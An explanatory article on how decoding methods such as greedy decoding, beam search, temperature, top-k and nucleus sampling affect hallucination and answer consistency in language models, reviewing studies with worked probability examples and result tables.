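# How top-k, nucleus and temperature sampling affect hallucination and consistency in language models

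## How do language models pick their words, and what counts as a hallucination?

A language model is a computer program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it uses the text so far to calculate how probable each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A separate rule, called the decoding method, then picks one. Some decoding methods always take the most probable token. Others, known as sampling methods, draw a token at random according to these probabilities, so a token with probability 0.04 is picked one time in 25 on average.

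Language models also produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that contradict the document a user asked them to summarise. Sampling is an obvious possible cause, since the one draw in twenty-five may be the wrong name or year. Experiments are needed to show how much it contributes, and their results are hard to interpret without knowing exactly what each decoding method does and what each researcher counted as a hallucination.

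### From scores to probabilities

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. For each token $v$ the network computes a score $z_v$, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

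$$P(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u}e^{z_u}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1. (From here on, $P(v)$ is short for the probability of $v$ given all the tokens so far.)

In an invented example, a model is continuing the text "The capital of Australia is" and has only three tokens to choose from: Canberra with a score of 3.11, Sydney with 0.41 and Melbourne with 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 22.5, 1.5 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 25, gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. Because an exponential is never zero, every token in a real vocabulary keeps some probability at every step, even tokens that would make no sense.

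### Searching for the most probable text

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step:

$$w_t=\arg\max_{v}P(v)$$

In the example, it writes Canberra every time. The method is fast and involves no chance, but it looks only one token ahead, and the best token now may lead to worse text later.

Beam search tries to correct this. It keeps a fixed number $B$ of partial texts, extends each of them by every possible token, and retains the $B$ extensions with the highest score, where the score is the sum of the log-probabilities:

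$$\text{score}(w_1,\dots,w_t)=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

At the end, beam search returns the highest-scoring text in the set. The score is a sum of log-probabilities, which each added token can only lower, so it favours short texts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common remedy of dividing the score by the text's length raised to a power between 0.6 and 1.

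Beam search and greedy decoding agree on a single step but can differ on the second. Suppose that twenty tokens can follow Canberra, each with probability 0.05, while one token follows Sydney with probability 0.95. The best two-token text that starts with Canberra has probability 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the best one that starts with Sydney has probability 0.06 × 0.95 = 0.057. A beam search of width two therefore returns the Sydney text, although the model gave Canberra fifteen times the probability of Sydney. The example is contrived, but it shows that the most probable text need not contain the most probable answer.

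### Drawing at random

Unrestricted sampling, also called pure or ancestral sampling, draws each token from the model's probabilities as they stand:

$$w_t\sim P(\cdot\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

It writes Canberra in 90% of attempts, Sydney in 6% and Melbourne in 4%.

Temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. The method divides every score by a number $T$ and then applies softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

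$$P_T(v)=\frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_{u}e^{z_u/T}}\;\propto\;P(v)^{1/T}$$

At $T=0.5$ this squares the probabilities, and the example becomes 0.994, 0.004 and 0.002. At $T=2$ it takes their square roots, giving 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14. So the chance of naming the wrong city is 10% at $T=1$, about 0.6% at $T=0.5$ and about 32% at $T=2$. As $T$ approaches zero the method turns into greedy decoding, which is why people often call greedy decoding "temperature zero". Temperature makes a bad token rarer or more common but never removes it.

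Top-k sampling does remove tokens. It keeps the set $A_k$ of the $k$ most probable tokens, gives all others a probability of zero, and rescales the survivors so that they add up to 1:

$$P_k(v)=\frac{P(v)}{\sum_{u\in A_k}P(u)}\quad\text{for } v\in A_k$$

With $k=2$, Melbourne drops out and the other two cities get 0.9375 and 0.0625.

Nucleus sampling, or top-p, rescales in the same way but builds its set differently. It goes down the list from the most probable token and stops as soon as the running total reaches a threshold $p$:

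$$A_p=\text{the smallest set } A \text{ such that } \sum_{u\in A}P(u)\ge p$$

With $p=0.95$, Canberra's probability of 0.90 is not enough on its own, but adding Sydney brings the total to 0.96, so Melbourne drops out again. With $p=0.90$, only Canberra would remain, so the model would always output it.

On this distribution top-k and top-p look interchangeable. The difference appears when many continuations are about equally good, as after "The story begins with". Let twenty tokens have a probability of 0.05 each:

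| Method | Peaked distribution (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) | Flat distribution (twenty tokens at 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | First token every time | One token every time |
| Unrestricted sampling | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.05 each |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.994, 0.004, 0.002 | 0.05 each |
| Temperature 2 | 0.68, 0.18, 0.14 | 0.05 each |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.9375, 0.0625, 0 | Two tokens at 0.50 each |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.9375, 0.0625, 0 | Nineteen tokens at about 0.053 each |

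Top-k keeps two tokens in both cases and discards eighteen good ways to begin a story. Raising $k$ to 20 would keep those story openings, but in a full vocabulary it would also allow seventeen more tokens after "The capital of Australia is", all of them unsuitable. Top-p keeps two tokens for the capital and nineteen for the story. Later rules, such as min-p, base the cut-off on the probability of the top token instead.

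In practice, people combine these methods. Aboulalaâ notes that temperature conventionally comes first, then top-k, then top-p, and the order matters. At $T=2$, Canberra and Sydney together have a probability of only 0.86, so a top-p threshold of 0.95 no longer excludes Melbourne, which has a probability of 0.14. A high temperature can therefore make top-p keep tokens it would otherwise exclude. It doesn't affect which tokens top-k keeps, because temperature leaves their ranking unchanged.

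Users of the newest commercial models often cannot change any of these settings, because the vendor chooses them. Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. According to Kimi's documentation, the company locks the temperature of its K2.6 model and fixes top-p at 0.95. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message that rejects a temperature of 0.1 and allows only the default of 1. OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns that support for parameters differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models.

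### Why developers turned to sampling

When a model's probabilities are reasonably accurate, choosing the most probable text mostly works for translation but fails badly for stories and other free writing.

Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, trained models on about 300,000 stories that Reddit users had written in response to short prompts. Beam search produced short, generic sentences and repeated phrases from the training data. Completely random sampling let in very unlikely words, and the model continued badly from them because it had never seen such mistakes in training. As a compromise, the researchers drew each word from the ten most probable, which is top-k sampling with $k=10$, and tuned a temperature for each model.

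Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of web documents, and collected 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens for each decoding method. They counted the passages that ended in a loop, meaning a phrase occurring at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, which is how hard a text is for the model to predict. A perplexity of 12 means that the average token was about as hard to predict as one of twelve equally likely options.

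| Source of text | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

Nearly three quarters of the greedy passages got stuck repeating themselves. This is partly because each time a phrase recurs, the model gives a higher probability to its recurring again, a feedback loop that Holtzman and colleagues also measured. Unrestricted sampling avoided the loops but produced nonsense, including an invented animal called the "umidauda". The researchers attributed this to the tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but whose combined probability is high enough that sampling regularly picks one. Cutting off the tail with top-p brought both figures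 close to those for human text. So did a large $k$ of 640, though the researchers found such settings prone to incoherence.

People do not write the most predictable text. Even if the top token had a probability of 0.90 at every step, random sampling would pick it 100 times in a row only about once in 38,000 attempts. Text made only of top choices is in that sense very unusual, and it gives the reader almost no new information.

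Holtzman and colleagues compared sampling methods on repetitive loops, predictability, variety of wording and how typical human raters found the text. They did not check whether the sentences were true. In their example continuation about stranded whales, the text from nucleus sampling avoided loops and gibberish but began to confuse whales with birds. The evidence that made sampling popular is therefore about style, and it doesn't show how sampling affects hallucination.

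*On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) compared decoding methods across translation, summarisation, dialogue, story writing and unprompted text. Greedy decoding and beam search did better on tasks where the input largely determines the output, while sampling did better on story writing. Practice has split along similar lines. Aboulalaâ describes beam search as largely abandoned for conversation and creative writing by 2026. Greedy decoding is still widely used, according to *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), and Google used it in its report on the Gemini models.

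### Faithfulness, factuality and two kinds of hallucination

A hallucination, in the broad sense, is generated content that lacks support from a source the model received, such as an article to summarise, or from established fact. Agreement with the source is called faithfulness, and agreement with the facts of the world is called factuality.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination, and most later work builds on this distinction. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source or misuses its content, while an extrinsic one adds something the source lacks. One of the paper's examples uses a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan as Goldsmith's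 likely Labour rival but doesn't describe him as a former mayor, so the hallucination is intrinsic. Another system's summary mentioned "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because no Nigel appears in the article.

Extrinsic hallucinations can be true. Two summaries of the same article, one of them by a BBC journalist, dated the election to 2016, which is correct but not stated in the article. On this point, the summaries are factual but unfaithful to the article. Hallucinations are common in both human and machine summaries. Annotators who checked 500 articles found them in 73% to 79% of the summaries by each of the four systems, and in 77% of the journalists' own. The journalists had written introductions to their articles and naturally included things they knew. More than 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations, however, were wrong. Maynez and colleagues argue for tolerating true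 additions, but acknowledge that the field has no consensus on this.

The definitions have since shifted, because people now ask chatbots many questions without supplying a source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta, keeps the two terms but measures extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data. It also treats factuality as a separate problem. Suppose someone asks a model in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and the model, whose training data end in September 2023, answers Tokyo. *HalluLens* does not count this outdated answer as a hallucination, because it agrees with everything the model had access to. But if a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, the answer Paris is an intrinsic hallucination, even though it is true, because it contradicts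 the document.

Defining hallucination relative to training data is clear in theory but hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data. Most experiments on decoding use simpler standards, checking output against a source text or against facts. A hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which standard was used, and rates based on different standards should not be compared directly.

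### Consistency and calibration

Semantic consistency is the degree to which a model's repeated answers to the same question mean the same thing. "Canberra" is consistent with "It's Canberra" but not with "Sydney". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Greedy decoding would in principle repeat the same date every time, which would make the answers perfectly consistent but would not make the date correct.

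A model is well calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often it is right. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, it should rain on about 30% of the days when a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. They reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated after its initial training on next-token prediction and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that adjusts a model by rewarding preferred outputs.

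Good calibration does not prevent errors. If a calibrated model gives its three candidate answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 on each of many questions, the first answer is correct for 90% of the questions, the second for 6% and the third for 4%. Greedy decoding then errs on 10% of the questions. Unrestricted sampling errs on about 18%, because it sometimes draws a wrong answer when the top one was right and only rarely draws the right answer when the top one was wrong. At $T=2$ the error rate is about 37%. No temperature brings it below 10% in this example, because those errors come from what the model does not know. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) makes the stronger, general claim that any model that gives every possible text some probability will hallucinate some of the time.

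### How researchers score hallucination

The simplest scores count shared words. ROUGE, the standard measure in summarisation, compares a summary with one that a person wrote, while other scores measure overlap with the source itself, such as by checking whether the names in the summary also occur in the document. Overlap is a poor test for misused words, since every name in "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" is in the article. Entailment models, which are classifiers that estimate whether one text follows from another, address this more directly. One of them, FactCC, labels each sentence of a summary as supported by the source or not, with no grades in between (*Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, 2026). In a third approach, one program writes questions that the summary answers, another answers them from the source, and a mismatch suggests a hallucination. Human judges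 compare the output with the source or look up the facts. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark the unsupported words in each summary. Of the automatic scores they tried, entailment agreed best with the annotators, though only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.43, against 0.20 for ROUGE's single-word version and 0.04 for question answering). Many recent tests use another language model to grade each answer against a reference or a set of instructions. This makes it practical to grade thousands of answers, but Kalai and colleagues caution that such a judge will occasionally mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

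## How can one unlikely word lead to an unsupported claim?

A false claim produced by sampling usually starts with a single draw. The model assigns a small probability to a token that doesn't fit, the sampler picks it, and every later token then depends on text that contains it. The harm depends on why the model gave that token any probability and on whether the rest of the text builds on it.

### Why bad tokens keep some probability

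Softmax never outputs zero, but a network could in principle give a bad token a probability of one in a trillion, which would be too low to matter. Training discourages this. For each token $v$ of real text, the training penalty is $-\log P(v)$. The penalty is 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred and 13.8 for one in a million, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Nobody can list in advance every token that might appear, so a model does best in training by giving every token a little probability.

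Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, turned this into a simple picture. They treat the model's probabilities as a mixture of two distributions:

$$P(v)=\lambda P^*(v)+(1-\lambda)Q(v)$$

Here $P^*$ is the true distribution, meaning how often each token would follow in real human text. $Q$ spreads probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary, and statisticians call mixing it in "smoothing". The weight $\lambda$ on $P^*$ is close to 1 and varies with the context. If it is 0.99 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, $Q$ adds only about 0.01/50,000, or one in five million, to the probability of each token. Together these additions come to 1%, so about one draw in a hundred comes from $Q$, which has nothing to do with the text so far.

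The effect is most severe in a 5-gram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the four before it by counting what followed those four words in its training data. Hewitt and colleagues generated text from one with and without smoothing, which gives some probability to words outside those counts. The unsmoothed text was locally coherent, but the smoothed text turned to nonsense as soon as the model drew one of those words. A passage about a metabolic disorder, for example, broke off into a string of unrelated words, including "Volvo" and "prostate". After the stray word, the last four words form a sequence that never occurred in training, so the model has no counts to use and its next prediction depends only on the smoothing.

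On this view, cut-off rules such as top-k and top-p are attempts at "desmoothing". They try to recover the set $S^*$ of tokens that have some probability under $P^*$. If a rule keeps the set $A$ and rescales to the probabilities $P_A$, it can go wrong in two ways, and Hewitt and colleagues add up the cost of both:

$$\beta_{\text{var}}\sum_{v\in S^*,\,v\notin A}P^*(v)\;+\;\beta_{\text{sup}}\sum_{v\in A,\,v\notin S^*}P_A(v)$$

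The left-hand sum measures the good text that the rule excludes, and the right-hand sum measures the bad text that it allows. The two weights $\beta$ set how much each matters.

Top-p often removes too many tokens. GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after a document's opening word "Donald", so top-p at 0.95 leaves "Trump" as the only possible continuation. Hewitt and colleagues count this as a fault, since a token with a probability of several percent almost certainly belongs to $S^*$. Their own rule, η-sampling, removes a token only if its probability is below both a fixed threshold and a second threshold that falls as the distribution gets flatter. But they judged the results by how plausible long documents looked to readers, and a rule that is too strict by that standard may suit someone who mainly wants correct facts.

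More fundamentally, smoothing explains how gibberish and absurdities get into sampled text, but not how plausible wrong names do. $P^*$ describes what people write, including false statements. Many people have written that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so Sydney belongs to $S^*$, and perfect desmoothing would leave it in.

### Stray tokens in a reasoning model

The tail still causes problems in recent models. In *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) describe a model from Zyphra that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. In an appendix, they examine short bursts of what they call gibberish, such as a single Tibetan character in otherwise sensible English reasoning about a drawing puzzle.

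To find such tokens, they flagged those that were rare in general and had a probability far below what an even spread over the vocabulary would give. For ZAYA1, which has a vocabulary of 262,272 tokens, the threshold is roughly one in two million. At the flagged points, the most probable token was a sensible continuation, most often "the". The three most probable tokens together typically had about 70% of the probability, so about 30% was left for all the others, and sampling sometimes picked a very unlikely one.

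Long outputs are much more likely to contain a stray token. If each token has about a 1 in 45,000 chance of being one, a fifth of 10,000-token responses will contain at least one. Washbourne and colleagues found a similar rate in their most degraded test version, where 19.9% of responses contained a flagged token. They then applied min-p, which drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With the fraction at 0.00001, the rate fell to 0.1%.

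Part of that fall follows from the definitions, because this min-p setting could let through a token rare enough to be flagged only where even the top token had a probability below about 5%. The result is good evidence that the gibberish came from sampling the tail rather than from another cause, such as corrupted memory. It isn't evidence that answers became more accurate, because the researchers counted stray tokens, not wrong conclusions.

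The text after a stray token mostly continued as if the token were not there, whereas the 5-gram model never recovered. Washbourne and colleagues still consider the tokens harmful because reinforcement learning rewards whole responses, so a correct answer with gibberish in the middle teaches the model to produce more gibberish. For a reader worried about false claims, though, a random Tibetan character is fairly harmless, because it is obvious and nothing later depends on it.

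### How small risks add up

A wrong date or name is harder to spot, and a long answer has many places for one. If each of $n$ positions carries an independent chance $e$ of a wrong token, then

$$P(\text{at least one error})=1-(1-e)^n$$

With a 1% chance at each of 100 fact-bearing positions, this is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

| Chance of error per position | 10 positions | 100 positions | 1,000 positions |
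|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The calculation has been used to argue against language models in general. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the popular version to a 2023 post by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, which called such models "doomed" in its title. The argument is that if every token can go wrong, a long output will almost certainly contain an error. But models now write many coherent pages, so some part of the argument must be wrong, probably the assumption that token errors are independent.

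Errors come in clusters, which the formula ignores. If an answer's 100 facts were either all right or all wrong together, the same 1% average error rate would give a 1% chance of any error, rather than 63%. Real answers fall somewhere in between, so for a given average error rate, flawed answers are rarer than the formula predicts but contain more errors. The formula also leaves out correction, where a model retracts a mistake a few sentences later.

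Nor do all tokens carry the same risk. Once a model has written "the United States of", the next token is hardly in doubt. Arbuzov and colleagues propose splitting an output of $n$ tokens into $k$ "key" tokens, where facts, logical steps or changes of topic are at stake, and the rest:

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

For example, if a 1,000-token answer has 50 key tokens with a 1% risk of error each and 950 others with a 0.001% risk each, it will be fully correct about 60% of the time. If every token had a 1% risk, the chance would be about 1 in 23,000. The estimate that 5% to 10% of tokens are key comes from other researchers' work on how many tokens depend on distant context, which is not quite the same as carrying a fact. The paper also acknowledges that nobody has yet measured all the terms of the equation together on one benchmark, so the equation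 is a reasonable proposal that has not been fitted to data. A follow-up in the same series, *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), re-examined the best-known cases in which accuracy drops steeply with length. It attributes the drop mainly to features of the task, such as how many facts an answer needs, rather than to the number of tokens. That is the reason for counting fact-bearing positions in the table above.

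Measurements from question answering also suggest that many answers contain errors even though few of their words are wrong. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B answer financial questions from supplied documents. An evaluator model compared each claim with the documents and marked the words that made it wrong, such as the "11.4%" in a sentence about falling revenue. On average, hallucinated tokens made up 2.77% of a response, and the median was 1.87%. The researchers also drew eight responses to each question, and in 94.7% of these groups at least one response contained a hallucination.

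These answers were not independent either, because some questions were much less likely than others to lead to hallucinations. In the main experiments, about 65% of the untrained model's answers to test questions contained a hallucination. If that chance applied to each answer independently, practically every group of eight would include at least one hallucination, but about one group in twenty had none.

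The figures are approximate. When people checked the evaluator on 90 samples, they found it had caught 92% of the hallucinated claims, but about a fifth of the claims it flagged were not hallucinated. More importantly for the effect of sampling, Li and colleagues did not vary the decoding method in this pilot, so the figures show how thinly errors are spread through a response but not how many came from unlucky draws.

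### When the model knows the fact, and when it does not

Whether a cut-off rule can stop a model from picking a wrong word depends on how probability is spread across the possible next words at that point. Two invented examples show this.

In one case, the model has learned the fact and gives the correct name a probability of 0.97. The next 39 tokens share 0.02, the rest of the vocabulary shares 0.01, and all of these tokens are wrong. In the other case, the question is where an obscure painter was born, which the model has not learned. Twenty towns, including the correct one, have a probability of 0.04 each, and another thousand share the remaining 0.20 equally.

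| Method | Chance of a wrong name when the model knows | Chance of a wrong name when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 95% |
| Unrestricted sampling | 3% | 96% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 2.0% | 95.0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0% | 95.8% |

(The greedy figure for the unknown birthplace assumes that the tie between the twenty towns falls at random.)

The choice of sampling rule matters a lot when the model assigns most of the probability to the correct name. Top-k at 40 keeps 39 wrong names, and rescaling makes each of them slightly more likely, a side effect that Holtzman and colleagues pointed out when they argued against a fixed $k$. Top-p keeps only the first token, which excludes all the wrong names. Over a hundred such facts, again assuming independence, unrestricted sampling has a 95% chance of making at least one error and top-k has an 87% chance, while top-p makes none. The errors are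 sampling errors in the full sense, because the model favored the correct name but the draw selected another.

When no town is clearly the most probable, the cut-off rules give similar results. Top-p keeps 770 towns to reach a combined probability of 0.95. Removing the tail would not help, because nineteen of the twenty leading candidates are wrong, and each is as probable as the right one. The only reliable way to avoid a false claim is to write something other than a town, such as "I don't know", and no cut-off rule can make that answer likely if the model gives it little probability.

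A flat distribution can reflect missing knowledge or, as with the story opening earlier, many good options, so a decoder can't tell from flatness alone when to be more cautious. Hewitt and colleagues note that some of the flattest distributions come after words like "The", which have an enormous number of good continuations in the training data. Top-p admits more tokens in both cases, which doesn't help the model get the painter's birthplace right. A model can also assign high probability to a wrong answer.

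There is some direct evidence that hallucinations tend to start where the model is uncertain. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) used a collection of responses in which annotators had marked every unsupported stretch of text. They recomputed the probabilities that four open models, three versions of Llama 2 and one of Mistral, had assigned at each token. They then tested how well entropy, a measure of how spread out these probabilities are, separates hallucinated tokens from supported ones. Their score is the chance that a randomly picked hallucinated token has higher entropy than a randomly picked supported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

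The score was close to 0.8 for the first token of a hallucination, but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens. The models' uncertainty was higher at the start of an unsupported claim, then fell to about the same level as for other text. Even a score of 0.8 is far from reliable for detecting hallucinations, and Snel and Oh found that it varied greatly between responses. The models are also old. Still, the drop after the first token is informative because a typical hallucination was six to eight tokens long, so most of a false claim consists of tokens that look ordinary given the first one.

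### What happens after the wrong token

One unlikely word can lead to an unsupported claim because the model treats words it has sampled the same way as words a user supplied. If it samples "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is", it becomes more likely to mention the harbour and less likely to give the national parliament's actual location, because it is now continuing a text by someone who believes that Sydney is the capital.

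Training adds to the difficulty because it uses text that people wrote, not the model's own mistakes. Researchers call this problem exposure bias, and Fan and colleagues encountered it with their story models. In *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, Krishnamurthy (2026) gives a mathematical version of the concern. If a network's layers pass on small changes in meaning at roughly their original size, nothing pulls the text back towards the facts after a mistake. This argument is based on the structure of the networks, and experiments are needed to show how often the problem occurs in practice.

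*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. GPT-4 answered only 17% of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT 40%.

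GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When Zhang and colleagues asked in a separate session whether 13 divides 9677, it correctly answered that it does not. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false justifications when they were presented in isolation, and ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own. Zhang and colleagues called this snowballing. The first word committed the model to an answer, and the model then produced false claims to support it, including claims it could identify as false.

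The models made these errors in the main experiments under greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, and error rates were about as high at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. Zhang and colleagues argued that top-k and top-p could not help either, since narrowing the choice only makes an immediate "Yes" or "No" more likely. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering did help. It removed every error on the senator questions and cut errors to 10% or less on the primes and 30% or less on the flights. The study's error rates are now mainly of historical interest, because the researchers picked questions that a model cannot reliably answer in one step, and many current models reason first by default.

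It left open whether snowballing also explains errors about obscure facts, where the model has not learned the correct answer. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested this in *From Architecture to Output*. They put 200 obscure factual questions to three models at temperature zero: GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and the smaller ALLaM-2-7B. From the 600 responses, they kept 111 in which the model stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They cut each response off at the wrong fact, inserted the correct one, and had the model continue. They also did the same with a *different* wrong fact.

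Replacing the first error with the correct fact cut the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%. The average number of later false or unsupported claims fell from 1.70 to 0.75, and the continuations were about as long as before. Taken alone, these results would seem to strongly support snowballing, in which an early error leads to later ones.

But the new wrong fact prevented later errors about as well as the correct one. Among the 97 cases where the model did not refuse to continue after either edit, 54.6% of the answers had no later error after the correct fact and 60.8% had none after the new wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). When the researchers asked the questions afresh, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases. So the models lacked the knowledge to answer, rather than having it and failing to use it.

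Sadi and colleagues offer two explanations for why later errors fell when the original wrong fact was replaced, but cannot distinguish between them. The wrong fact may have led to a particular chain of elaboration, which any replacement interrupts. Or some of the later errors may have been separate inventions that happened to appear less often once the text changed. The second explanation is quite plausible because they selected answers that had already gone badly, and almost any fresh continuation would be expected to go somewhat better. A comparison with small edits that left the wrong fact in place would have helped. Also, 72 of the 111 cases came from ALLaM-2-7B, so the results are weaker evidence about the two larger models.

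Their paper includes a cleaner demonstration that models follow the text already in their context. They placed a false statement, such as that Australia's capital is Sydney, among up to thirty true ones and asked small open models about it. Pythia-2.8B repeated the falsehood 95.5% of the time in the longer texts, and nearly as often for facts that it answered correctly without any text. The prompt told the models to answer only from the text, which partly explains the result, and a model generating its own answer has no such instruction.

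Results are more reassuring for longer free writing. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies with greedy decoding. They split the biographies into single facts, and an automatic checker looked up each one. After one false fact, the next was slightly more likely to be false too, with a correlation of about 0.1, but there was no detectable link between facts further apart. They also falsified the opening sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had the model continue.

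| Share of correct facts | Original opening | Falsified opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| All sentences after the first | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The planted errors led to almost no further errors. Accuracy did fall from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones, but Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model using up its most reliable knowledge and moving on to less reliable details.

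These results can be reconciled by how much later claims depend on the early error. If a model wrongly says that a number is not prime, only a false factor can support that answer, so one error forces another. Little in an actor's biography depends on his day of birth, so a model can get the date wrong and still get the films right. An early error is therefore likely to be more dangerous in a proof, a diagnosis or a causal explanation, where later claims often have to agree with it, than in a list of separate facts. This is an inference across studies with different models and tasks, because none of these experiments varied the degree of dependence directly.

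Some proposals reduce the randomness of sampling as a sentence proceeds. If the later tokens of a false claim follow from its first token, reducing randomness in those later draws comes too late to prevent the claim, though it may still help the model get a new fact right further on. The experiments on how errors spread mostly used no sampling, so they show the effects of a wrong token but not how many more wrong tokens sampling adds. Measuring that requires running the same model on the same inputs under different decoding methods.

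## How much more do dialogue systems hallucinate when they sample?

In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) generated replies from a GPT-2 dialogue model using several decoding methods and had people check them for hallucinations. About 21% of replies contained a hallucination under greedy decoding, compared with between 32% and 40% under sampling.

### Counting hallucinations by hand

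Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on OpenDialKG, a set of conversations about films, books, music and sport. One speaker in each conversation had access to a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as "The BFG, written by, Roald Dahl". The model wrote the next reply based on the conversation so far and the relevant triples. In one conversation about Dahl, it said he also wrote *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, which are by H. G. Wells.

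The researchers collected 300 replies for each of five decoding methods. Three annotators compared each reply with the triples, and the majority decided whether it contained an extrinsic hallucination, an intrinsic one or both. They sorted the remaining replies into faithful ones and generic ones, such as "I don't know about that". The first column below adds up the three kinds of hallucinated reply.

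| Decoding method | Any hallucination | Extrinsic only, with 90% interval | Faithful | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 21.3% | 17.7% ± 2.6 | 69.0% | 9.7% |
| Beam search | 25.7% | 18.3% ± 2.8 | 68.0% | 6.3% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 31.7% | 25.3% ± 2.1 | 64.7% | 3.7% |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 33.0% | 23.3% ± 2.2 | 59.9% | 7.0% |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 40.3% | 28.3% ± 1.5 | 55.0% | 4.7% |

For extrinsic hallucinations, which were by far the most common, the greedy interval lies below the intervals of all three sampling methods. The beam search interval just touches that of top-p at 0.5. The greedy and beam search intervals overlap almost completely, so the data don't show which method produces fewer extrinsic hallucinations.

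The published intervals look too narrow. With 300 replies and a rate near 25%, chance alone gives a 90% margin of about 4 points, roughly twice what the appendix reports. In a recalculation from the totals with these wider margins, greedy decoding is still clearly better than every sampling method, but the gap between beam search and top-p at 0.9 becomes borderline significant (p ≈ 0.10).

Greedy decoding also produced the highest share of generic replies, which can hardly contain a hallucination, but this explains little of its advantage. Among non-generic replies, 24% of the greedy ones contained a hallucination, compared with 33% for top-p at 0.9. The sampled replies read no worse. Annotators judged 99% of the top-p replies grammatical and 84% coherent, compared with 96% and 82% for greedy decoding.

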